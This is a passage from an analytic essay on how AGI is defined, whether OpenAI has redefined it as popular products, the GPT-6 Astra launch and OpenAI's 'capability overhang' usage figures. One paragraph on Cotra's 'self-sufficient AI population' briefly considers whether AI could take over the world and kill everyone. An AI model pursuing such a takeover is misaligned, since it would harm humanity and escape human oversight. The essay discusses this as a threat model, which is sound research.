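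One of Morris and colleagues' six principles for defining AGI is "Focus on Potential, not Deployment". They argue that a system should count as AGI if it can demonstrably do the required tasks well enough, whether or not anyone has released it. They contrast a definition that requires AI to have replaced a certain amount of labour with one that requires it to be capable of doing so. Requiring deployment, they argue, adds hurdles that aren't technical, including law, social acceptance, ethics and safety. A regulator could then postpone AGI by refusing a licence. It would also be strange to have to release a possibly dangerous system to find out whether it was AGI. Morris and colleagues use the same principle to argue for testing dangerous abilities in isolation.

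"Levels of AGI" criticizes OpenAI's Charter for defining AGI by economic value. A system might be capable of valuable work but produce no value because of legal or social barriers, so the Charter's definition seems to require deployment. The paper also questions whether economic value covers all of general intelligence, since artistic creativity and emotional intelligence often have no clear price. Its own scale would rate a superhuman, general system as such even if it were kept from the public, and an everyday chatbot as "Emerging AGI" whether it had one user or eight billion.

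The framework does take ordinary users into account in another way. Morris and colleagues estimated that DALL-E 2, an image generator from OpenAI, was an "Expert" system at drawing but perhaps only "Competent" in practice, because most people couldn't write the prompts that got the best results. They recommend benchmarks that measure performance as deployed. This is consistent with their own principle, because how well a system works for an ordinary person doesn't depend on how many people use it. A million extra users could not raise DALL-E 2's deployed performance by a level, though a better interface could. Morris and colleagues also separate work on models, which moves systems along the path to AGI, from work on interaction between people and AI, which makes those systems usable and useful, whereas OpenAI's prediction combines the two.

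Other researchers have criticised the scale for making generality all or nothing. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a proposal by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel to replace "narrow" and "general" with five levels based on how wide a range of tasks a system has mastered. On a graded scale, a company could make measurable progress by extending its system to new kinds of work, but not by finding new customers for work the system already does.

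Google DeepMind has since moved toward psychological testing. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) list ten mental faculties, including memory, reasoning, attention and social cognition. They propose to test AI systems on unpublished tasks for each faculty and compare the results with those of a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. The result is a profile rather than a single number, showing what share of those adults the system beats on each faculty. They would test whole systems with their built-in tools, so a better scaffold or a new product feature can improve the profile. To predict economic effects, they recommend separate tests of the work a system will do.

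Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, do produce a single number. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and they borrow their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a standard model of human intelligence that psychologists built from more than a century of test results. Ten abilities each contribute up to 10% of the score, and 100% means AGI:

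| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

The 57% score is for a 2025 model and is a poor guide to the models of December 2026. Hendrycks and colleagues say they are measuring "human-level AI, not economy-level AI", and that their score doesn't directly predict automation or the spread of AI through the economy. Gaining more users would not raise a model's score.

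The equal weights are debatable. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, imagines a system that scores 90% on speed and zero on storing long-term memories. It gets nine points for speed, although it is doubtful that a system that can't retain anything new should count as generally intelligent. A system with no long-term memory can never score above 90% in total, so this objection has less force against the definition of AGI than against using the total to measure progress. A company can raise the total for years by improving everything except memory.

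In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skill over a range of tasks, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it has had and how hard it is to generalise from that experience. With unlimited practice or built-in knowledge, a system can become very good at a task while showing little intelligence.

Suppose a company trains its chatbot on a billion users' conversations and the chatbot becomes better at bookkeeping. Its skill and its experience have both increased, and Chollet's measure depends on both. If a second system reaches the same standard after seeing ten sets of accounts, the second system is more intelligent. Data from users could therefore improve a product a great deal without bringing AGI, in Chollet's sense, any closer. The locked-up system would also fall short if its makers had trained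 it separately for every existing job and it couldn't learn a new one about as quickly as a person.

On the test that grew out of this view, the best models have caught up with people quickly. ARC Prize's *Results* for November 2026 list scores on ARC-AGI-3 of 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2. Faisal (2026) notes in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 got its perfect score in the scaffold that preserves a model's reasoning, not in the standard one. The number of moves matters more to Chollet's definition than the number of games solved, because it shows how much experience a player needed. When GPT-6 Astra could keep its earlier reasoning, it used fewer moves than the median successful human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize, which had tested about 500 members of the public, had expected people to stay ahead on this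 measure.

ARC Prize still doesn't call Astra AGI. Unlike much of life, the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the foundation said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Its caution is about the range of skills the games cover, not how many people use Astra.

The verdicts on the two imaginary systems are as follows:

| Definition or benchmark | Locked-up system | Everyday chatbot | Do more users bring the goal nearer? |
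|---|---|---|---|
| Charter, as a state of the world | No | No | Yes, if the system is good enough |
| Charter, as an ability | Yes | No | No |
| $100 billion in profits | No | Possibly | Yes |
| Nadella's 10% growth | No | Briefly, at best | Yes |
| Patel's 95% of knowledge work | Yes | No | No |
| Humanlike internal workings | Depends how it works | Depends how it works | No |
| *Levels of AGI* | Yes | "Emerging" only | No |
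| *A Definition of AGI* | Almost certainly | No | No |
| Chollet's efficiency at learning | If it learns new jobs efficiently | No | No |

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, tried a similar exercise on the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under a definition based on task performance. Under the economic definitions, it couldn't be settled without evidence that AI was replacing labour. A single author chose and scored the definitions, so other people might get different results. But the exercise supports the same division as the table, in which only the economic definitions depend on how the world uses a system as well as on the system itself.

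### General intelligence as a collection of services

All these tests apply to one system at a time. K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* that general intelligence need not come as one system. He described a growing collection of AI services, each limited to one kind of task, such as translating, designing circuits or developing new services. Once the collection could do nearly everything people wanted done and extend itself to new tasks, it would have the abilities people expect of AGI, even though no single service was general.

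Drexler's view gives the best reason to count products as progress toward AGI. *Levels of AGI* would classify a thousand expert tools for a thousand trades as separate narrow systems, none of them AGI, while Drexler would count them together as a large part of a general system. If the bank's accounts tool is the first to do its job properly, releasing it fills a gap in that collection, but it does so because the service now exists, however many customers it has. The everyday chatbot would remain a single modest service. A collection that the public couldn't use would still qualify as general if it could also extend itself to new tasks.

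Patel recounts a dinner at which a biologist told him and an AI researcher that her work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher replied that one could easily train a system for that. Patel objects that a job contains a hundred such tasks, which vary between laboratories and from day to day, and that building a training process for each isn't worth the trouble, whereas a person just learns them. If every new service takes engineers months, much of the collection's generality comes from the engineers. Drexler would answer that developing services is itself a task for AI, so the dispute is over how quickly and cheaply AI can do it.

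Coding agents make this less hypothetical, and they are the case where use comes closest to being progress in itself. A bookkeeper who has an agent write a program to process a client's unusual foreign invoices, and then shares the program, has used one service to add another to the collection. Someone who judges the collection by what it already contains should count that as a small step, but someone who judges it by what it could readily produce would say the agent already had the ability.

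### Milestones other than AGI

Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, tries to avoid the term AGI. In January 2026 she proposed forecasting a "self-sufficient AI population" instead, meaning AI systems together with the chips, power stations, factories and robots that keep them running. The test is whether the AIs could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. They would have to repair their hardware, mine and refine materials for new chips, and eventually invent replacements for whatever ran out. Cotra thought such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten.

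Cotra's milestone depends on deployment. Even if AI could run power stations, people might still be running them, and the AIs could then lose power if those people died. Cotra calls this dependence "a feature rather than a bug". She expects AI companies and chipmakers to automate their own work soon after they can, and someone who doubts this disagrees with her about the future, not just about a definition. Deployment also matters to her interest in whether AI could take over the world, because AIs that still needed people to keep the power on could not kill everyone without destroying themselves.

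The locked-up system fails this test because it controls no mines or chip factories. The everyday chatbot also fails, and its eight billion users don't help it pass. The test counts deployment in the supply chain for AI, so robots at a single quartz mine would count for more than a billion people asking a chatbot for recipes. A milestone can therefore include deployment without counting broad public use as progress.

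Toner would use several milestones in place of AGI, including self-sufficient AI, fully automated AI research, and AI that is as adaptable as people. She still expects some thresholds to matter a great deal, and wants people to say which one they mean and why.

Narayanan and Kapoor deny that AGI is a milestone. They contrast it with the Manhattan Project's atomic bomb, whose explosion was unmistakable and whose effect on the world was immediate. They argue that no particular level of AI capability stands out as the one that matters, and that even a very capable system would have little economic effect until people had built products around it, trained workers and changed how organisations run, which they expect to take decades. In their view, if a company announced that it had built AGI, businesses and governments would have no reason to do anything differently.

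They acknowledge one serious exception, which is that AI might learn to improve itself faster and faster, with effects sudden enough to justify an early warning system. But they point out that definitions of AGI don't capture this, since AGI could exist without such self-improvement, and such self-improvement could happen without AGI. Cotra's milestone requires AI to have spread through a whole industry, not just to have reached a threshold of capability, so it is not a direct counterexample to their thesis either.

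Narayanan and Kapoor care about adoption more than most people in this debate. They think the outcome of competition between the United States and China will depend on which country puts AI to better use, not on which builds AGI first. But they don't regard better use as a step toward AGI. In their view, a system's effects depend so heavily on what people later do with it that people can sensibly call it AGI only in retrospect.

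## Whether AI companies have redefined AGI as useful products

Critics accuse AI companies, especially OpenAI, of stretching the term "AGI" to cover useful everyday products. Gaining users can bring AGI closer under some economic definitions, but not if AGI is defined as an ability. Changing the definition would be an easy way for a company to make its user numbers count as progress toward AGI.

Suppose a ferry company promises an "all-weather" ferry and defines that as one that sails in any storm. If it later sells tickets for an "all-weather" ferry that stays in port in high winds, it has redefined the word, because the company now applies it to something its earlier definition excluded. Other behaviour can look similar. The company might have explained the word in two different ways, which is vagueness, or it might stop using it. It might also build a new ferry and honestly believe that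 it can sail in any storm. In that case the definition hasn't changed, and the company's claim can be tested when a storm comes.

The claim that AI companies have redefined AGI as useful products goes further than saying they have lowered the standard. A company could lower the level of ability it requires for AGI and still define AGI by ability. To support the claim, critics need evidence that companies now define AGI by usefulness or popularity instead.

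### AGI in the Microsoft agreement

In 2019 OpenAI treated products as separate from AGI. When Microsoft invested that July, OpenAI wrote that the obvious way to cover its costs was to build a product, but that doing so "would mean changing our focus". It planned instead to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. For years, the partnership included a clause under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the clause's wording from 2019 onward.

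The clause gave OpenAI a financial reason to announce AGI early and Microsoft a financial reason to want no announcement at all. In December 2024, The Information reported how the two companies had dealt with this conflict in 2023, based on documents that OpenAI had given to investors. According to a summary that Willison quotes, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems with "the ability to generate" the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion.

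The reported profit target in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft comes closest to a real redefinition of AGI. A popular product could meet it without outperforming people at most economically valuable work, the standard in OpenAI's 2018 Charter. But the reported wording is "only when", which makes the profits a necessary condition and perhaps not a sufficient one. The target made AGI harder to declare, probably to stop OpenAI from ending Microsoft's rights with a premature announcement. Nadella evidently thought the target would be hard to meet. Gizmodo's *Will 2026 Be the Year That the AI Industry Stops Crowing* quotes him doubting that AGI "as defined, at least by us in our contract" would come any time soon.

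In January 2025, The Verge's *OpenAI's Sam Altman says 'we know how to build AGI'* reported a rumour that OpenAI planned to combine its language models into one product and call it "AGI", possibly to reach the profit target sooner. Labelling a product that way to satisfy a contract would have been just what the critics describe. But OpenAI did not sell GPT-5, a system combining several models that it released in August 2025, as AGI.

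OpenAI announced on 28 October 2025 that it could still declare AGI, but that an independent panel of experts would now have to verify the declaration (OpenAI, 2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless, then make it the linchpin* objected that the companies had published no definition, no criteria and no names of panel members. In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement, quoted by Willison, that the contractual definition "remains the same", so readers who hadn't seen the definition still couldn't tell what it was.

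The arrangement lasted six months. On 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison inferred that the clause was no longer in force, and the other terms are consistent with that.

| Agreement | Test for AGI | What would follow |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, as reported | Systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits | Microsoft loses rights to OpenAI's technology |
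| October 2025 | OpenAI declares AGI and the panel agrees | OpenAI stops sharing revenue with Microsoft, whose cloud service loses its exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to developers. Microsoft also loses access to OpenAI's research methods, which would end in 2030 anyway |
| April 2026 | None | Nothing |

Since then, OpenAI executives have gained nothing from Microsoft by saying that AGI has arrived, and they no longer have to convince a panel that it has.

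### A word out of favour

In public, Altman had been bullish about AGI at the start of 2025, writing in January that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI". A month earlier he had predicted that it would arrive sooner than most people expected and "matter much less". Heath's article *Sam Altman lowers the bar for AGI* contrasted that prediction with OpenAI's earlier talk of a technology that could "elevate humanity". But the prediction is weak evidence that Altman had lowered the bar. He could have had the same technology in mind as before and merely expected the world to change slowly, much as Narayanan and Kapoor do.

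A passage OpenAI published in March 2025, quoted by The Decoder, is more telling. The company used to imagine AGI as a sudden moment when its systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. It now expected "a series of systems of increasing usefulness", with the first AGI somewhere along the way. Expecting gradual progress doesn't lower the standard for AGI, because systems can reach the same level gradually. But OpenAI could have written "increasing ability", which is a different measure from usefulness, since a spreadsheet is extremely useful but not at all general.

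The same month, OpenAI's *Leadership updates* (2025) said that use by hundreds of millions of people "helps make our research better" and helps the company begin to deliver on its mission. It treats use as a cause of progress and a benefit to the public, but doesn't equate ChatGPT with AGI.

By late summer the term AGI was out of fashion. Altman told CNBC that it was "not a super-useful term", and Goldman (2025), in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift*, found that others were turning away from it too. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had predicted in April that AGI would arrive within three to five years, but was now urging the industry to stop fixating on superhuman AI. Goldman attributes the shift mainly to disappointment with GPT-5. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, compared Altman to a cocaine salesman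 who says it is unclear whether cocaine is really a drug. He thought Altman was avoiding the term to avoid regulation.

Others followed, according to Gizmodo, including Salesforce chief executive Marc Benioff, who called AGI marketing "hypnosis", and Anthropic's president Daniela Amodei, who called the term "outdated". Gizmodo suspected that the industry was backing away from the term because language models could never reach AGI. Whatever the motive, these people were dropping the term rather than redefining it.

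### "We built AGIs"

Altman came much closer to redefining AGI in a podcast interview in late 2025. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"*, he proposed that everyone agree AGI "kinda went whooshing by", and added, "okay, fine, we built AGIs". He also said of AGI that "we never defined that".

OpenAI's Charter, by then more than seven years old, had defined AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The models of 2025 did not, so Altman was applying the word to something his own company's definition excluded. By the ferry test that is redefinition, even if "okay, fine" sounds like he was conceding the point to move on to superintelligence. His candidate definition of superintelligence, which does not depend on the number of users, was a system that could do a better job than any person, even one with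 AI to help, as president of the United States, head of a major company or scientist in charge of a very large laboratory.

In early 2026 Altman told Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". A few days later, according to *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*, he explained that he had meant this "as a spiritual statement, not a literal one", and that getting to AGI would take "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs". He therefore still recognized a literal meaning of AGI, under which it had not yet been built and required more research. ChatGPT was already one of the most widely used products in the world, so if AGI had come to mean a useful product, OpenAI would not have needed any breakthroughs to reach it.

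The best evidence that the term "AGI" was moving toward products is Fidji Simo's job title at OpenAI. Simo joined as chief executive of applications and by spring 2026 was "CEO of AGI deployment". Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026) described Simo in April as the head of AGI deployment, and Fortune (2026) gave the full title in August, after Simo had stepped back. The Chinese financial site CFi.CN, in *OpenAI AGI高管因病离职 公司推超级App* (2026), connected the change with a plan to combine many abilities in one "super app". Reports that OpenAI renamed its whole product organisation have much weaker support. Smith (2026), in *OpenAI Renames Product Org to 'AGI Deployment'*, makes the claim in an AI-generated article that relies on a social media post.

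Simo was in charge of products under both titles, so "AGI" replaced "applications" as the description of her job, which gives critics a fair point. But a title can name a goal that hasn't been reached, as "minister for full employment" does. OpenAI has also long used the word decoratively. Goldman notes that its head of sales once called her team "AGI Sherpas". Altman and Pachocki's "personal AGI" is a similar phrase, though it at least describes something that OpenAI still has to build.

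though it at least describes something that OpenAI still has to build.

### The launch of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Greg Brockman, the company's president, called it a "generational leap" and ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). He expected people to look back and date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. He left it to others to decide whether Astra qualified, but added, "I think we're there" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). This was his personal opinion, and Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) noted that the company was not officially calling the model AGI.

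Nearly everything OpenAI presented that day was about Astra's abilities. It had trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs, or specialised AI chips, in its largest training run so far. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists scores of 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath and 100% on the cybersecurity test ExploitBench. Fried reports that Astra could lay out a printed circuit board and draft a tax return from a wage statement, and that it had helped improve a result on the gaps between prime numbers.

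Brockman emphasized computer use most, in which the model looks at the screen and works the mouse and keyboard as a person would. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he explained that earlier systems needed a specially written connector for each program and could not use the many programs that had no way to attach one. He called the new ability "almost this universal connector". This is an argument about generality, because it concerns how many kinds of task one system can do. When the interviewer asked whether Astra was a model release or a product release, Brockman said the two blur together but that it was "first and foremost a model release".

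OpenAI had initially limited Astra to a small set of organisations, so hardly anyone could use it when Brockman welcomed the world to the AGI era. ChatGPT had about a billion users by then, but OpenAI had never announced an AGI era on the basis of that number. Brockman told Stratechery that chat as a product is "not necessarily aligned with more intelligent models", because people who use it as a search engine may not benefit from a smarter model. The critics also distinguish popularity from capability.

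The timing of executives' references to AGI also suggests that the term has not come to mean a popular product. If it had, they should have used it with increasing confidence as ChatGPT's audience grew throughout 2025 and 2026. Instead, they stopped using it after a disappointing model and resumed after an impressive one.

Altman also used ability as a test for AGI. According to Axios (2026), he said at a preview for customers that he expected Astra to be the first model that "actually invents new things in a way that matters", and called this "a very AGI-like thing".

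Nobody at OpenAI said what would have counted as Astra falling short of AGI. When a reporter asked Brockman whether the company was formally declaring AGI, he said the term no longer had a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (The New Stack, quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, 2026). He told Stratechery that AGI was "this blurry thing" and predicted that some model around Astra would cross "most people's AGI threshold". On another podcast that week, Altman called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). Siegler thinks AGI had become a marketing term and Brockman saw no downside in using it as one.

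If Brockman had meant that Astra met the Charter's definition, he could have tried to show it. Showing that Astra could use a computer would not have been enough, since nurses, cooks and roofers do much valuable work away from a screen. OpenAI has its own test of economically valuable work, GDPval, but the launch materials left it out, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived*. A company that believed it had met its old definition would have had good reason to include the result, though the omission doesn't show that Astra did badly.

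OpenAI has also defined AGI as systems that are "generally smarter than humans", which is the definition Constantin gives. A system that works only on a computer could meet this definition more easily than the other. A company with two definitions can meet the easier one while its audience remembers the harder one, without having to announce a change.

OpenAI had commercial reasons to use the term AGI loosely even without the Microsoft clause. Fortune reported in August that OpenAI was preparing to go public the following year, and its competitors Anthropic, Meta and Google all announced new models in the week of the launch. Four days after the launch, Jensen Huang wrote that "AGI has arrived" with Astra. Huang is chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, OpenAI's preferred supplier of computing hardware, so he was praising a customer's product.

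OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* sales page for businesses, published a week after the launch, says that most AI systems are of little value until a company has prepared its data, redesigned its workflows and built custom integrations. It then says, "Astra changes that". If so, a better model closes part of the deployment gap, which is awkward for OpenAI's December 2025 proposal to close that gap by helping people use AI well.

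### How researchers responded

Information Age asked two Australian specialists about Brockman's claim, and both rejected it, for different reasons. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, thought Astra had not reached the standard. He said he would be amazed if it matched all human cognitive abilities, and was confident that people would find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do" at which it failed. He also said that ARC-AGI-3, the puzzle games on which Astra had done so well, measures only one part of general intelligence.

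Walsh's standard is stricter than OpenAI's, because a system could outperform people at most paid work and still fail at something an eight-year-old finds easy. His prediction will probably hold, but that would not refute a claim to have reached AGI as the Charter defines it.

Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation and governance at the University of Sydney, argued that the public evidence can't show that Astra is AGI because there is no stable definition to judge it against. "Generally smarter than humans" leaves open which humans, at which tasks, and with what tools or scaffolding. The same objection applies to anyone who is sure that Astra isn't AGI. Like Morris and colleagues, Johnson also questioned the Charter's use of economic value as the threshold.

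Some researchers hold that AGI arrived long before Astra. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in a 2023 essay, *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, that the leading language models of the time were the first true examples. They compared these models to ENIAC, the 1945 computer, which was primitive by later standards but still general-purpose. Their argument rested on the range of tasks that one model could handle, including tasks nobody had trained it for. People who accept this argument can call today's systems AGI without redefining the term, however many people use them. They would also have to conclude that the era Brockman welcomed everyone to had begun several years earlier.

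In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that talk of AGI makes it harder for researchers to choose good goals. One trap they describe is an "illusion of consensus", in which people appear to share a goal because they use the same word. Another is treating the choice of goal as a neutral technical matter when it depends on what people value, which is close to Johnson's point about economic value. They recommend that researchers pursue specific goals and accept that there are many worthwhile ones.

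OpenAI has moved partway toward redefining AGI as a useful product. In autumn 2025, Altman and Pachocki set the goal of a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, and said they would "define what that means" rather than try to satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI. The Decoder complained that this lets Altman pick whatever performance goal he likes. The worry is reasonable, but an outsider can check a named job and a date far more easily than a spiritual concept of AGI.

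OpenAI's record is better explained by vagueness about what AGI means than by redefinition, and the vagueness has been convenient for the company. Goldman cites a Wired report that people inside OpenAI debated whether publishing a paper on measuring AI progress could make it harder for the company to declare later that it had achieved AGI. A published scale would have made that claim testable, which is presumably why some people there were nervous about publishing it.

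### The "Super Intelligence" order

The US government openly relabelled AI within weeks of the Astra launch. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the order was meant to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence". Compton (2026) writes in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that "Super Intelligence" became the government's preferred term for AI in official documents and communications.

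AI developers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect that goes beyond human abilities. The order applies the word to AI in general, so a program that sorts a department's incoming mail changed from "artificial intelligence" on 28 September to "super intelligence" two days later, although its performance had not improved. Less than a year earlier, Altman had suggested that the word should mean a system able to run the country better than any person.

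Trump defended the new name as more accurate, saying in December, "It's not artificial, it's super" (quoted in Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). But the order did not depend on any new discovery about what the technology could do, and it changed the name before defining it. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition.

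OpenAI has issued no comparable instruction to call ChatGPT AGI, and when Brockman announced the AGI era, he could point to a new and much stronger model. The order's effect is clearer than that of his announcement, but getting people to follow it has been difficult. Trump has called anyone who doesn't use the new term "the enemy", and in early December Giella found that some federal agencies were still writing "AI".

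## How far typical use lies from the frontier

If AGI is an ability, what people do with AI can still be evidence of how close AGI is. The strength of that evidence depends on how much of the best systems' ability people ordinarily use. OpenAI calls the gap "capability overhang" and thinks it is large and growing. But OpenAI has used the term for three different gaps and has measured only one.

OpenAI has described a gap between what AI can do and the value people get from it and, elsewhere, a gap between what AI can do and how people typically use it. The headline figures in OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) compare heavy users of ChatGPT with typical users, so they measure neither gap. OpenAI calls this comparison "a practical measure of the capability overhang" but acknowledges in a footnote that it doesn't capture the most that AI tools can do.

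Some people can use AI far more than others even if everyone is getting all the help they could from it. Suppose a woman with twelve bank statements and a bookkeeper with forty clients use the same AI system equally well. The bookkeeper will use it far more because she has more accounts to do. Usage can also differ little between people when everyone is missing a great deal of what the system could do for them, for example if even the heaviest users only asked for recipes.

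### Counting reasoning tokens

A reasoning model works through a problem before it answers, using tokens that are mostly hidden from the user, and it tends to produce more of them when the question is harder. OpenAI used the number of these reasoning tokens as its main measure of depth of use. It counted them only for subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, which costs $20 a month, because they all get reasoning models and tools automatically. This makes the comparison fairer but leaves out subscribers to the more expensive Pro plan and free users, who are most of ChatGPT's audience.

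| Who is compared | What OpenAI counted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Plus subscriber at the 95th percentile and median subscriber | Reasoning tokens per user | 7 |
| The same two | Reasoning tokens per message | Almost 3 |
| Average OpenAI employee and typical Plus subscriber | Reasoning tokens per user | 15 |
| Leading and lagging countries, out of more than 70 | Reasoning tokens per Plus user | 3 |
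| Singapore and a typical country | Coding messages per user, on all plans | More than 3 |
| Leading countries and the median country | Use of advanced tools per Plus user | 2 to 4 |

The first two ratios suggest that heavy users also send more messages, perhaps two and a half times as many as the median subscriber. OpenAI calls the figure for its staff conservative because it leaves out Codex and other tools its engineers rely on. But the figure compares an average with what seems to be a median, and a few extreme users can greatly raise an average. OpenAI's employees also work on AI all day, so most people in other jobs could not reach their level of use.

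Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam ranked highest in reasoning tokens, ahead of many richer countries, which is odd if reasoning tokens show how well a country uses AI. In its note on methods, OpenAI suggests that where $20 is a larger share of income, the people who pay it may be unusually intensive users. If so, the ranking partly reflects who subscribes in each country.

OpenAI also found that most active paying users of ChatGPT Enterprise, its product for large organisations, had tried each of three tools, though 19% had never used data analysis, 14% had never used reasoning and 12% had never used search. As heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* points out, some of the 19% may have jobs with no data to analyse.

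In August, OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* compared whole companies, contrasting the tenth of its business customers that use AI most with the tenth in the middle. In June the top group generated 8.3 times as many output tokens per active user, up from 2.6 times in January. Use at the middle companies had also grown over the year, roughly doubling or nearly tripling depending on the industry. But coding agents produce long outputs, and Codex by then accounted for 64% of the tokens that business customers generated in Codex and ChatGPT together. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) explains that this share reflects the length of agents' tasks as well as how often people use them. In May, OpenAI had reported a gap of 3.5 times between leading and typical firms, and the number of messages explained only 36% of it.

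Tokens measure effort, which is a poor guide to results. When OpenAI changed two settings for GPT-5.6 Sol on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games, the score nearly tripled while the model produced a sixth as much output. That would be shallower use if measured in tokens. Someone who has to repeat a badly worded request uses more tokens than someone who words it well the first time, and OpenAI could raise everyone's count by making the model reason longer by default. The count also doesn't show whether an answer was correct or whether anyone needed it. OpenAI acknowledges in *Enterprise signals* that a short response can be highly valuable and a long one may add little.

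### Whether users or products are to blame

Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's chief economist, thinks the trouble is how people use the models. According to Semafor's *AI's challenge is not the tech, but the user* (2026), he told a conference in February that employees give AI tasks that are too small, as when they treat a chatbot like a search engine, or too big, such as a billion-dollar problem.

In *How will OpenAI compete?*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same low use. He suspects that talk of a "capability gap" is a way to avoid admitting that ChatGPT lacks clear product-market fit, meaning it doesn't meet a need strongly enough for people to keep coming back. He argues that a better model may not help people who can't think of anything to do with ChatGPT this week. They may be stuck in front of an empty text box, or a chatbot may be the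 wrong product for their needs.

Evans calls ChatGPT use "a mile wide but an inch deep" because only 5% of users paid and 80% sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025. These figures show that few people had made it central to their working day, but not that most used it only once or twice a week, as he suggests. A thousand messages a year is nearly three a day, and some of those users will have joined partway through the year.

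OpenAI also gains from persuading people that they use AI too little. Heise online notes that wider use would primarily benefit OpenAI, and that OpenAI can't see how much a country uses its competitors' models. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, says openly in *The Work Now Within Reach* (2026) that the company's business model lets it "earn revenue as that use grows".

OpenAI has some evidence for its view. Fleurique Franke, a Dutch doctor with about 4,300 patients, set up custom versions of ChatGPT that draft replies to patients from national guidelines, which she then checks and personalises. She estimates that this saves a third of her time. The model could draft such replies before she set anything up, so a doctor with the same subscription who never thought of it would be missing a real benefit. Her case is what an overhang should look like, though OpenAI chose the example. OpenAI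 also cites a survey of 9,000 workers in almost 100 companies, in which those who used more advanced features reported saving more time. But people whose jobs offer more time to save may also be more likely to seek out those features.

People also seem to learn with practice. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that, six months after signing up, users sent 50% more messages a day than at first and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The second figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because it counts every kind of task a user has ever tried and so can't go down.

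The clearest evidence on who is responsible for this gap comes from the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, when ChatGPT began sending some questions to a reasoning model automatically. Soon afterwards, Altman said that the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus users from 7% to 24%. Users had hardly had time to become more skilled, so the rise points to the change in the product. Willison (2025) took the figures to show how few people had ever used the old menu to switch away from the default model.

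On 11 December 2025, OpenAI stopped automatically switching free users and subscribers to Go, its cheapest paid plan, to reasoning models. Gizmodo's headline, *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*, attributes the change to cost-cutting. Twelve days after the change, OpenAI published its prediction about the deployment gap. OpenAI may have had good financial reasons, but its choice of defaults caused part of the gap between what its models could do and what people got from them, and training users would not have closed that part.

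### The model that most people get

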